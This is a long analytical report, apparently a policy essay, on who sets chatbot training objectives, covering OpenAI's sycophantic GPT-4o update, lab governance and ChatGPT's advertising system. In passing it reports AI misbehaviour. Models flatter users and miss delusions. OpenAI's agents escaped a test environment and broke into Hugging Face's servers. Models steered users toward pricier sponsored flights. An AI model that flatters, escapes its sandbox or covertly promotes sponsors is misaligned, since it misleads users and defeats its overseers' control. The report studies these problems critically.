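The Model Behavior team tried HH and objected, but had no power to stop it. With a veto, the team could have kept HH from the public if it had been willing to block a popular update on a judgement of tone. That would have spared users four bad days but left them with GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report no objection to GG from the team, which had spent years turning the chatbot from what they call a "prudent robot" into a warm friend. People who make a chatbot a little warmer each time may be slow to notice that it has become too warm.

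A veto can also delay good updates. Outsiders cannot tell how many it would have delayed, because OpenAI has not published how often its testers disliked a candidate that turned out to be fine.

A sycophancy test would have helped with both versions. Staff could have run it on GG in March, and in April they could have used it to measure what made Model Behavior uneasy and weighed the result against the return rate. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had built one in 2022 and OpenAI had begun work on its own. However, someone would still have had to judge how much flattery to accept in exchange for an improvement in mathematics. When OpenAI restored GG, Altman had already acknowledged that it was too sycophantic, and the company kept it for its other abilities.

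Separation alone might have changed little, because an insulated team with the same tests could easily have launched HH. Even if the people choosing among the candidates had not answered to anyone responsible for usage and had never seen a return rate, they would still have known that HH had passed its tests and that users preferred its responses. They might also have had their own reasons to want users' approval, because OpenAI watched LM Arena closely and a high ranking there brings prestige to researchers as well as customers to the company.

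Separating control could have made more difference earlier. A team that wasn't judged on usage would have had less reason to put off the sycophancy test, and perhaps more patience with the staff who warned against relying on user preferences. This is plausible, but neither account shows that OpenAI delayed the test because of its usage goals. OpenAI may not have thought the problem urgent. It admits that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

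Closeness to users also helped OpenAI recover. Users complained at once, staff were already watching their feedback, and the company decided within two days of completing the release to withdraw HH. Turley's product team and the others working on ChatGPT then met in a "war room" to find the cause. A more isolated objective-setting team might have heard the complaints later. On balance, the April decision is strong evidence for better measurement, fair evidence for a veto and rather weak evidence for separation.

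### GPT-5 and the return to growth

According to the Journal's report, OpenAI declared a "code orange", an internal alarm, over sycophancy in spring 2025 and put more people on the problem. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less effusive and pushed back more against delusions. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose team compared the two models, found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

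Many users disliked GPT-5's colder manner, and the backlash led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o for paying subscribers (Roytburg, 2025). Altman told Platformer that only "a very small percentage" of people had formed relationships with a model. Users who complained were not necessarily asking for flattery, since a model can be friendly without agreeing with everything. But OpenAI now had evidence that correcting the flattery could hurt its business.

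In October, Turley declared a second Code Orange, this time over growth. The first, about six months earlier, was a response to the chatbot being too eager to please. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley wrote of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

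Early in December, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on LM Arena, Altman declared a "code red", which ranks above code orange according to Search Engine Journal. Schechner and colleagues report that his memo told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals include the kind of one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. In the longer text Low reprints, Altman calls this the company's first priority and says it should top rankings such as LM Arena.

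The memo does not show that OpenAI repeated its mistake. User signals are informative, and by then the company had committed to testing for sycophancy. Altman believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on feedback. OpenAI said that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review and extensive testing. The company still had an obvious reason to use these signals, which had raised daily use by what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump.

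The code red also shows where a narrow separation would fail. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman postponed advertising plans to concentrate on ChatGPT, so he was giving up a source of revenue to make the product better and more popular. A rule that kept advertising staff away from reward signals would not have affected that decision. Separate reporting lines would not have offered much protection either, because the instruction came from the chief executive.

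### What the lawsuits add

Litigation in 2026 has produced serious allegations about GPT-4o but, so far, little new evidence about the April decision. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a mother alleges that OpenAI designed the model to maximise engagement and that the model encouraged her daughter's suicide. Alice Carrier died in July 2025, more than two months after the rollback. One of the sycophantic replies in the complaint is dated 21 April, three days before the release of HH began. If the dates are right, they support the view that the problem extended beyond HH. The complaint's claim that Altman overruled his safety team concerns GPT-4o's original launch in 2024, not the April update.

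Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It pleads everything else on "information and belief", meaning that it thinks the allegations are true but cannot yet prove them. PPC Land reports that Florida's case includes OpenAI's own admission about GPT-4o. Eight more states filed suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these states present sycophancy as evidence that the company worked to increase engagement and make users dependent. The April episode supports a weaker claim, that OpenAI released a sycophantic model partly because people liked it, but does not show that anyone there wanted sycophancy.

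Internal records could settle more of this. The messages in Model Behavior's Slack channel, and the record of who read them before 25 April, would show whether the people who approved HH had a vague or specific warning. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* describes a subpoena from New York's attorney general that covers how OpenAI keeps users engaged and its models' sycophancy. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law, for *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026), that it was cooperating with the states' investigation.

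## Who sets objectives inside the AI laboratories?

Researchers build the reward signals at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. None has announced even functional separation between those researchers and its revenue units, and each company's chief executive has authority over both. The companies differ in who writes the specification, how closely the people who train the models work with the people who sell them, and who can overrule the executives.

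| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the specification | A model policy team, with approval from many departments | A few researchers | Company staff, as short guidelines for the Gemini app | Company staff, as internal standards |
| Who trains the assistant | Post-training researchers | Research staff | Google DeepMind, which also runs the app | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
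| Who can stop a launch | Executives, or a committee of the nonprofit parent | The chief executive and a designated safety officer | Executives, advised by an internal council | Executives |
| Who can overrule the executives | Directors whom the nonprofit appoints | Directors, most of whom a trust can elect | Alphabet's board | A board that Mark Zuckerberg controls through his votes |

### Who writes the specification

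OpenAI involves the most people in writing its specification, the Model Spec. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, said that a model policy team develops the document and a separate alignment team helps train the models. He was speaking during the court battle between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says that any employee can propose a change and that dozens have contributed text. A "broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version, and staff from research, product, safety, legal and communications give input.

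The company reports that these people often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely. It doesn't explain who decides when they can't agree, so an outsider can't tell whether product staff could block a rule against flattery or only argue against it.

The Model Spec contains an explicit rule about money. OpenAI added the "No other objectives" section in September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), about five months after the GPT-4o update. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) bars the model from pursuing "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers". The rule has the highest level of authority, so no user, app developer or system prompt can override it. In one example, someone on the free plan is thinking of upgrading but is short of money and mostly needs quick coding hints and help with emails. The model should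 compare the plans and mention that the free one may be enough. Urging the person to upgrade would break the rule.

This protects users from a model that pushes OpenAI's products, but not from one that pushes another company's. A shop that builds an assistant on an OpenAI model may instruct it to steer shoppers towards the shop's own products, and the Spec gives following such an instruction as an example of good behaviour. The rule also constrains only the goals that the model pursues, and a revenue goal can shape a model in training without the model pursuing it. If engineers rewarded responses that brought people back the next day, the model might become warmer and more flattering without mentioning a paid plan, and someone checking its answers against the example above would find nothing wrong.

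Anthropic leaves its constitution to a much smaller group. The main author is Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads the company's work on Claude's character, and Joe Carlsmith and Chris Olah wrote substantial parts. None of them runs a product or sales team. Anthropic explains in the document that income from Claude pays for research and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms, so good work for customers serves its mission. But it does not want Claude to value that commercial success for its own sake. Claude may take into account legal, financial or reputational harm that its conduct could do to the company. Otherwise it should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people.

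Anthropic also concedes in its constitution that a wiser civilisation would develop AI under less commercial pressure. The admission is candid, but it does not limit what the company may reward in training.

Google's public guidelines for the Gemini app are short and mostly list harmful outputs to avoid, which leaves the people who train the assistant to decide much of its manner. Meta's rules for its chatbots became public only because Reuters obtained them in August 2025. The rules ran to more than 200 pages and allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

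Meta's chief ethicist and staff from its legal, public policy and engineering departments had approved these standards, and none of them had sales jobs. Reuters also reported that Zuckerberg had complained to managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. The approvers may have felt that pressure, or they may have judged badly. Either way, giving the decision to people outside sales is evidently not enough to produce rules that protect users.

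### Who sets the rewards

In April 2025, OpenAI's Model Behavior team saw HH, the sycophantic candidate, only after others had trained it. That changed in August. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality* describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, moved the team's roughly 14 researchers into Post Training, a larger research group, where they reported to its head, Max Schwarzer. Joanne Jang, the team's founder, left it to start a new group working on interfaces.

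The move brought people who were good at judging a model's manner closer to the rewards that produce it. It also ended the team's partial separation from the trainers, which may have made it harder for the team to object to the trainers' work. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which effect was larger.

OpenAI's job advertisements give some idea of what such researchers do now. *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* places a Personality and Model Behavior team within a "Personal AGI" team and states the aim of understanding how individual users want ChatGPT to behave. *Agent Post-Training, Personality* seeks recruits to improve reward models and the objectives used in reinforcement learning. They also study user signals to learn which behaviours create "trust, satisfaction, continued use, and successful outcomes", and work closely with the ChatGPT and Codex product teams.

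Continued use is an engagement metric, so these researchers study engagement even though they work in post-training rather than a growth department. The same advertisement also lists making a model that handles disagreement honestly as an aim, but doesn't specify how much each aim counts. Still, it shows that a company can keep its objective-setting team in research while routinely giving that team commercial information and partners.

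Google has combined research and product more fully. In October 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the team that runs the Gemini app into Google DeepMind, its research laboratory, under Demis Hassabis. Pichai said the change would improve feedback loops, get new models into the app faster and make post-training more efficient. The move appears to give the research side more power, since product managers now report to a scientist, but it also makes Hassabis responsible for the success of an app whose monthly user numbers Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports to investors. If a team judged on user growth counts as a revenue unit, Google has put one under the same manager as a team that sets training objectives.

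The New York Times reported in December 2025 that Meta's executives disagreed about what the company's new AI team should prioritize. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, reportedly wanted the team to train its model with Instagram and Facebook data to improve Meta's feeds and advertising. Alexandr Wang, who led the team, argued for catching up with OpenAI and Google before turning to products.

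Wang was defending research from the advertising business because he wanted a stronger model sooner. The report does not show that he was doing it for the sake of users. A research team with more independence from revenue may use it to try to beat other laboratories or rank high on a public leaderboard. Meta also had no single policy on separating research from revenue, since the engineers who built its Instagram and WhatsApp characters were openly training for engagement.

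Anthropic has published little about who sets its reward weights or whom they report to. It sells mostly to businesses and programmers, who pay for completed work, so it has less reason to reward time spent in conversation than a company that depends on consumer attention. This difference in incentives could change if the company's customers change.

### OpenAI's safety teams and the research department

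In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose job grew from vice president of research to vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* notes that it was the second such move in less than two years. OpenAI had also dissolved several separate groups:

- Superalignment, which it had promised a fifth of its computing power, in May 2024
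- AGI Readiness, in October 2024
- Mission Alignment, in February 2026, after 16 months

When Jan Leike left as co-head of Superalignment, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Heidecke's responsibilities had included rule-based reward systems, which score a model's responses against written rules. His staff therefore helped shape models as well as inspect them, so the reorganisation affected both objective-setting and safety review.

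A second report came in August, when the Financial Times wrote that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, which added the denial to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) includes the same statement.

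OpenAI says it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, and that all of them report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times also described senior staff with separate subjects. The dispute is about whether those people still form a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. One person, Jain, still oversees the work, and according to WIRED she reports to Glaese, a research executive.

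None of this merged safety with sales. OpenAI's revenue organisation had its own chief, Denise Dresser, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports that Dali Rajic, from the security firm Wiz, replaced her when she left in August. No published account has Glaese or Jain reporting to that organisation. A critic can fairly say that the July change made safety reviewers less independent of the people who build models, but the evidence does not support the claim that it put them under the revenue organisation.

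Company leaders could still put commercial pressure on the people who set training objectives. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. Senior people also move between technical and commercial work. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told reporters in July that he had concentrated on computing power and "model execution" the year before. By August he was meeting more customers and building a leadership team that he hoped would overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. Functional separation, as Europe's telecoms regulators describe it, would include staff rules restricting such moves.

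### Who can overrule the executives

OpenAI has the most detailed arrangement for overruling its executives, largely because two states insisted on it. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended this control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, objected. In October 2025 they accepted a different plan, in which the business became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

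The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee is the part of this plan that most directly affects launches. It can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it to go ahead, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI (2025) also requires a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

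Other terms protect the committee's independence. Its chair, Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a director of the company. The company must supply staff and technology free of charge when the nonprofit needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

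That last duty is stronger than anything the other three companies have published, but its reach depends on what counts as a safety issue, which the California agreement does not define. Suppose the directors had to choose between a flattering model that people return to daily and a plainer one that they use less. They are allowed to consider the lost subscriptions only if flattery is a matter of product quality rather than safety. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, which supports treating flattery as a safety issue. Most choices of reward weights will never look like safety issues, and the committee has no stated role in making them.

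It is also unclear how freely the committee would use its power. All its members except the chair may also serve as directors of the company. In November 2025 it had four part-time members and no permanent staff. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Managers may drop a plan because they expect the committee to refuse it, and the public would never hear of that. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell whether a veto goes unused because managers respect it or because nobody expects the committee to use it.

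The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the company's directors. They hold this power through a special class of shares that gives them no claim on profits, and they choose their own successors. They picked Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both have experience running a large business, which suggests that the trustees did not see their task as keeping commercial people off the board.

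The Trust has no stated power to stop a particular launch. Under Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and they would generally inform the board and the Trust before going ahead. The trustees are therefore well placed to replace directors who neglect the mission over several years, but not to prevent an individual mistake. Shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without its consent if a large enough majority agrees.

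After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's founders spent years negotiating for a stronger arrangement, a legal structure like a nonprofit's. They argued that a single corporation should not control very powerful AI. The founders were seeking at least what telecoms regulators call legal separation. Google was paying for the research and did not want to give up control of it, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that it had ended the talks without agreeing. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and in 2024 the Gemini app team joined them.

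Meta has no comparable body. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he makes the final decision in disputes like the one between Wang and the product executives.

### The dismissals of October 2026

A formal right to object is less useful if people fear losing their jobs for using it. OpenAI's employees had reason to think about this in October 2026, when the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

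OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of what the three researchers had done.

Korbak says he was told he lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for that investigation and says talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. He had been working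 with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni focus on the effect on their former colleagues in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that employees had been free to raise safety concerns and consult outside experts, and that if normal conduct can suddenly become grounds for dismissal, everyone "is left guessing where the line is".

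Both accounts could be partly true. A company may have a legitimate rule about confidential material and apply it to people whose work had made them inconvenient. Without the investigation's findings, an outsider can't tell whether that happened. The case is poor evidence about commercial control of training objectives, because the three worked mainly on monitoring and evaluating models, and neither side has said that the dispute concerned reward signals or revenue. It is better evidence that a separate objective-setting team would need protection, since the company that gives the team its veto also employs its members.

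### The laboratories' case for integration

Chen defended the July reorganisation by arguing that safety work needs "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. His argument is strong, and the GPT-4o episode supports it, because OpenAI's research on related problems was not part of the release process.

Managers have a strong reason to overrule a reviewer who objects to a finished model, because rejecting it may waste weeks of training and annoy people expecting a launch. A researcher who helps design the training can raise the same concern when it takes an afternoon to address. In the earlier example of three changes that together trained the model to flatter, a colleague inside the training team could have reduced the weight on approval before the run began.

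The pace of model releases strengthens the argument. Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that the time between releases had become much shorter. A separate department that needs several weeks to examine each model will either delay most of them or start approving them after only a brief review.

Integration also means that the same people hear complaints about both harm and excessive caution, which makes them more likely to find a sensible balance. A team that hears only about harm has little reason to worry about a model that refuses harmless requests or adds too many warnings to its answers. TNW adds that colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, and that many security organisations have moved their specialists in with engineers for this reason.

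Users' reactions exposed faults that internal tests had missed in HH and in one of Meta's character models. Google said it moved the Gemini app team to speed up this kind of feedback. A laboratory that cuts its researchers off from the product may end up training models for what researchers imagine users need, which may differ from what users actually need.

OpenAI's conduct since its reorganisation also suggests that an integrated company can restrain itself, even to its commercial disadvantage. In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a level the company considered critical. It has not said who made that decision.

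Most of these arguments support putting safety specialists among the researchers who train models, but not making either group answer to someone with a growth target. Critics mainly object, TNW reports, that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product than one that reports separately. A research chief also has a stake in launches, even if they have less of a stake in subscriptions.

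The need for user feedback favours close contact between researchers and product teams, but a company could share the feedback and still let researchers decide what to do with it. Product managers would probably reply that researchers who can ignore them eventually will, and that a shared boss settles disagreements much faster than two separate departments would. The dispute is over how much a company loses when its product staff must persuade researchers instead of instructing them. Google and OpenAI say that close contact makes them faster, but they have not published a measurement of the gain.

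### What outsiders can check

The public can read the specifications of OpenAI and Anthropic and compare them with how the models behave. OpenAI makes this easier by publishing a set of test scenarios based on the Model Spec. Anyone can ask ChatGPT whether to upgrade and see whether it pushes them to buy. OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California are also public. OpenAI must report on progress towards its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter.

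Reporting lines are harder to follow. TechCrunch reported the Model Behavior team's move from a memo it had seen, and WIRED reported the safety teams' move from another. The Information sells subscribers a chart of more than 30 people with power at OpenAI, which has roughly 4,500 employees. Even a perfect chart would not show who can veto a reward signal, how much user approval counts toward the total reward, or whether the people who decide earn bonuses for growth, and none of the four companies publishes this information.

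Outside inspectors may learn more. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced the first phase of a programme that lets four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, carry out assessments inside the company. The dismissed researchers had urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes with the company, conversations with employees and publication. The announced subjects are the models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Assessors examining alignment could find that a model flatters people, but the announced subjects do not include who chose the rewards that taught it to do so.

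## Can advertising be kept apart from a chatbot's answers?

ChatGPT is a current test of whether advertising can be kept apart from a chatbot's answers, because OpenAI has promised to earn money from ads without letting them affect what ChatGPT says. The company announced the plan on 16 January 2026 and began testing ads in the United States on 9 February. Two days before the announcement, Google had insisted that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling" (Schneier on Security, *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, 2026).

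Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, set out the company's advertising rules in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Under "answer independence", ads do not influence answers, which OpenAI optimises for what is most helpful to the user. Under "long-term value", the company says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust and experience above revenue. It also promises to keep conversations private from advertisers and to offer a way to avoid ads.

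The pledge about time covers only time spent, so a company could keep it and still train a model to bring people back every day, which also creates more chances to show ads. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the February launch post, has a passage headed "Long-term value" but leaves out the sentence about time spent. It refers readers back to the January principles, so the omission is not a retraction.

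### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI's engineers described their system in *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, which appeared on OpenAI's *Engineering* page on 21 October 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises the design, and OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, explains who sees ads and how OpenAI prices them. Together they describe roughly this sequence:

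1. The system checks the account. Adults on the Free and Go plans may see ads. Subscribers to Plus, Pro and business plans do not, and neither does anyone who OpenAI knows or predicts is under 18.
2. It turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and looks for ads that match.
3. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
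4. Filters check each candidate's eligibility, its relevance and the engagement it is likely to get. They also apply policy rules and the advertiser's targeting and budget, and remove duplicates.
5. An auction picks the winner and sets the price.
6. A last check can suppress an ad that is inappropriate for the conversation or arrives too late.
7. ChatGPT shows the ad below its reply with a label, and a separate model writes a neutral introduction.

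The policy rules include a filter for sensitive subjects, and at launch OpenAI ruled out ads near topics such as health, mental health and politics. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT as Platform Reaches 1.2 Billion* (2026) adds that the safeguards are also meant to keep ads out of conversations where users are emotionally vulnerable. OpenAI has not published an error rate for this filter, which has to classify a huge number of personal chats.

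OpenAI calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". It does not give its formula, but in the standard version each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up:

price per click = runner-up's score / winner's relevance

Suppose someone asks for a dinner recipe. A cookware shop bids $5 a click with a relevance of 0.4, for a score of 2.0. A meal-kit company bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9, so it wins with a score of 2.7 and pays 2.0/0.9, or $2.22, a click. The cookware shop could still win with its less relevant ad by raising its bid to $7, so weighting bids by relevance makes it more expensive to buy the slot with a poor match but doesn't prevent it.

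So the advertising side has its own ranking objective, which, according to the help page, aims to maximise value to both advertisers and users. Such an objective is normal for an ad system. The question is whether it has any influence on the model that writes the answers.

### What the answering model can see

"Ads do not influence answers" could mean that advertisers cannot buy a favourable answer, that the ad system sends nothing to the model that writes the answers, or that advertising income does not affect how OpenAI trains its next model. A company could keep any one of these promises and break another.

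OpenAI's design mainly addresses what the ad system sends to the answering model. EconoTimes reports that the advertising services, models and code are separate from the system that generates replies, so an advertising failure does not delay an answer. The ad system receives information from the conversation, but EconoTimes describes no step that returns the chosen ad to the answering model. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026), Asad Awan, who leads OpenAI's advertising work, told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model".

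Outsiders can confirm part of OpenAI's account. AI Beat (2026) summarises a technical analysis of what ChatGPT sends to a user's browser. The ads arrive in the same stream as the answer, between pieces of the model's text, but as separate structured objects. That fits OpenAI's account, since ads written by the model itself would not need separate objects. The analysis can't rule out a hidden instruction on OpenAI's servers, because the browser never receives the model's full instructions.

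The separation matters because models don't reliably resist such instructions, as Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiments showed. *Just Ask for a Table* describes a test of 23 leading models by Wu and colleagues. After only mild encouragement from the operator, most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. If ChatGPT's answers are independent, it is probably because OpenAI keeps the ads away from the model, not because the model would refuse to promote them.

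Newer ad formats will make it harder to keep advertising apart from ChatGPT's answers. In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes these as agents sponsored by a business that people can talk to after clicking an ad. A user who has just discussed running shoes with a shop's agent may go back to ChatGPT and ask which pair to buy. If ChatGPT can read the earlier chat, its context includes the shop's sales pitch. If it can't, the user has to explain everything again, and a product manager will be tempted to give ChatGPT access to the chat.

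Other companies place ads closer to the answer. In some markets, ads can run inside Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

### Can an advertiser buy an answer?

OpenAI sells advertisers views, clicks and campaigns aimed at outcomes such as purchases, but it does not sell mentions in ChatGPT's answers. Advertisers also don't learn which conversations their ads matched. OpenAI's system writes the matching queries, and Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that advertisers cannot see them.

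The Star-Telegram describes a small test by a firm called Floodlight. Searches for baby carriers brought up ads from L.L. Bean and a sporting goods store, while ChatGPT's answers consistently recommended Ergobaby, which had bought no ads. The result is consistent with ads not influencing the answers, but it is weak evidence. Ergobaby is a well-known brand, and ChatGPT could easily recommend it even if its answers modestly favored advertisers. The article also uses the result to urge companies to buy ads.

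A better test would be to ask the chatbot the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads, before and after a brand starts advertising. If the brand's share of recommendations rose only on the accounts with ads, that would indicate advertising was influencing the answers.

The most careful outside study so far examined who sees ads on ChatGPT, not whether ads change its answers. Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts and recorded the ads that ChatGPT showed them. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that accounts representing lower-income users were more likely to see ads, and that consumer goods dominated. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa also discuss who sees the ads in a 2026 Brookings article, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*. The findings suggest that lower-income users would be harmed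 most if ads ever began to affect the answers beside them.

OpenAI's own evidence is about trust. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low rates of people dismissing ads, and in August it said its measures remained strong, but it did not publish the figures. Even excellent figures would show only that users believe the answers are independent, and users may not notice steering. Most of the steered participants in Salvi and colleagues' study did not. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an experiment that put ads inside a chatbot's answers, many participants detected them, partly because the chatbot behaved differently from the ChatGPT they knew. The researchers warn that ads could be harder to spot if a mainstream chatbot introduced them itself.

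### Does advertising income influence training?

Advertising could affect later models even if the model that writes the answers never sees an ad. Ads can earn more when people send more messages, come back more often or talk more about things they might buy. A company that chooses between candidate models by how much people use them therefore also favours models that bring in more ad revenue, even if nobody is thinking about ads.

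OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year in late August. Suppose a candidate model ends its replies with a follow-up question, and people send 5% more messages as a result. If the number of ads rose in proportion and the price per ad stayed the same, that habit would be worth about $50 million a year. The motive for choosing this model would be hard to establish, because follow-up questions are often useful and a product manager could sincerely argue that the change might help users.

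However, the same $1 billion comes to less than a dollar a year for each of more than a billion weekly users. A Go subscription costs $8 a month in the United States, or $96 a year. OpenAI would lose money if it drove away one Go subscriber to earn a little more ad revenue from each of fifty other people. The company probably has a stronger financial reason currently to sell upgrades than to increase ad views, though its Model Spec also bars the model from pursuing upgrade revenue.

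That balance may change. The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* reports that OpenAI's ad business at times seemed like an afterthought earlier in 2026, but that the company has since released a flurry of products to attract advertisers.

Influence on training is the hardest of the three to check. If free and paying users get the same underlying model, any habit it learned in training will appear in both groups, so comparing accounts with and without ads will not reveal it. Comparing this year's model with last year's would show a change in behaviour, but it would be hard to attribute that change to advertising because the training text, methods and users have also changed. Inspecting the browser doesn't help either, since the influence would have occurred months before the conversation. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for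 Business and Human Rights, points out that users cannot audit answers for a subtle commercial bias because they have no access to the training data or fine-tuning process.

Running adverts on separate code does not by itself keep advertising income from influencing decisions about the model. OpenAI says that it optimises answers for helpfulness, but it has published no rule that keeps advertising figures away from the people who choose reward signals or approve launches. Internal records could settle much of the question, because they would show whether advertising income appeared among the A/B test results for a candidate model and whether anyone responsible for that income helped choose the model.

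### Hitzig's objection

Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned as the ad test began and explained why in a New York Times essay in February 2026. She worried that later ads might not follow the company's principles, though she expected the first ones to and did not call advertising immoral. She argued that OpenAI was building a business with strong incentives to override its own rules, and that it held an unprecedented record of people's private thoughts, since they tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs. She compared the company to Facebook, which had made early promises to its users and later eroded them.

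OpenAI's published rules have changed quickly since then, although its central promise has not.

| | At launch in February 2026 | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | The United States | 89 |
| Choosing between competing ads | The most relevant goes first | An auction weighted by relevance |
| How companies buy ads | Through sales staff, agencies and partners | Also through a self-service site |
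| Where ads appear | Below answers | Also during image generation, in a US test |
| Talking to an advertiser | Not offered | Sponsored Agents, in a test |
| Ads do not influence answers | Promised | Still promised |

None of these changes breaks the promise, and most are what any growing ad business would do. They are also consistent with Hitzig's forecast of what would happen once the income became hard to give up, and ten months is too short a time to refute it. In August OpenAI said it would explore ways for businesses to interact with people "in more native ways". Native advertising usually means ads that resemble the material around them.

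A company that tracks users' trust may also face pressure to make its advertising labels less noticeable, since doing so could improve its numbers. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which users trusted the AI less when a product they had explicitly asked for carried an advertising disclosure.

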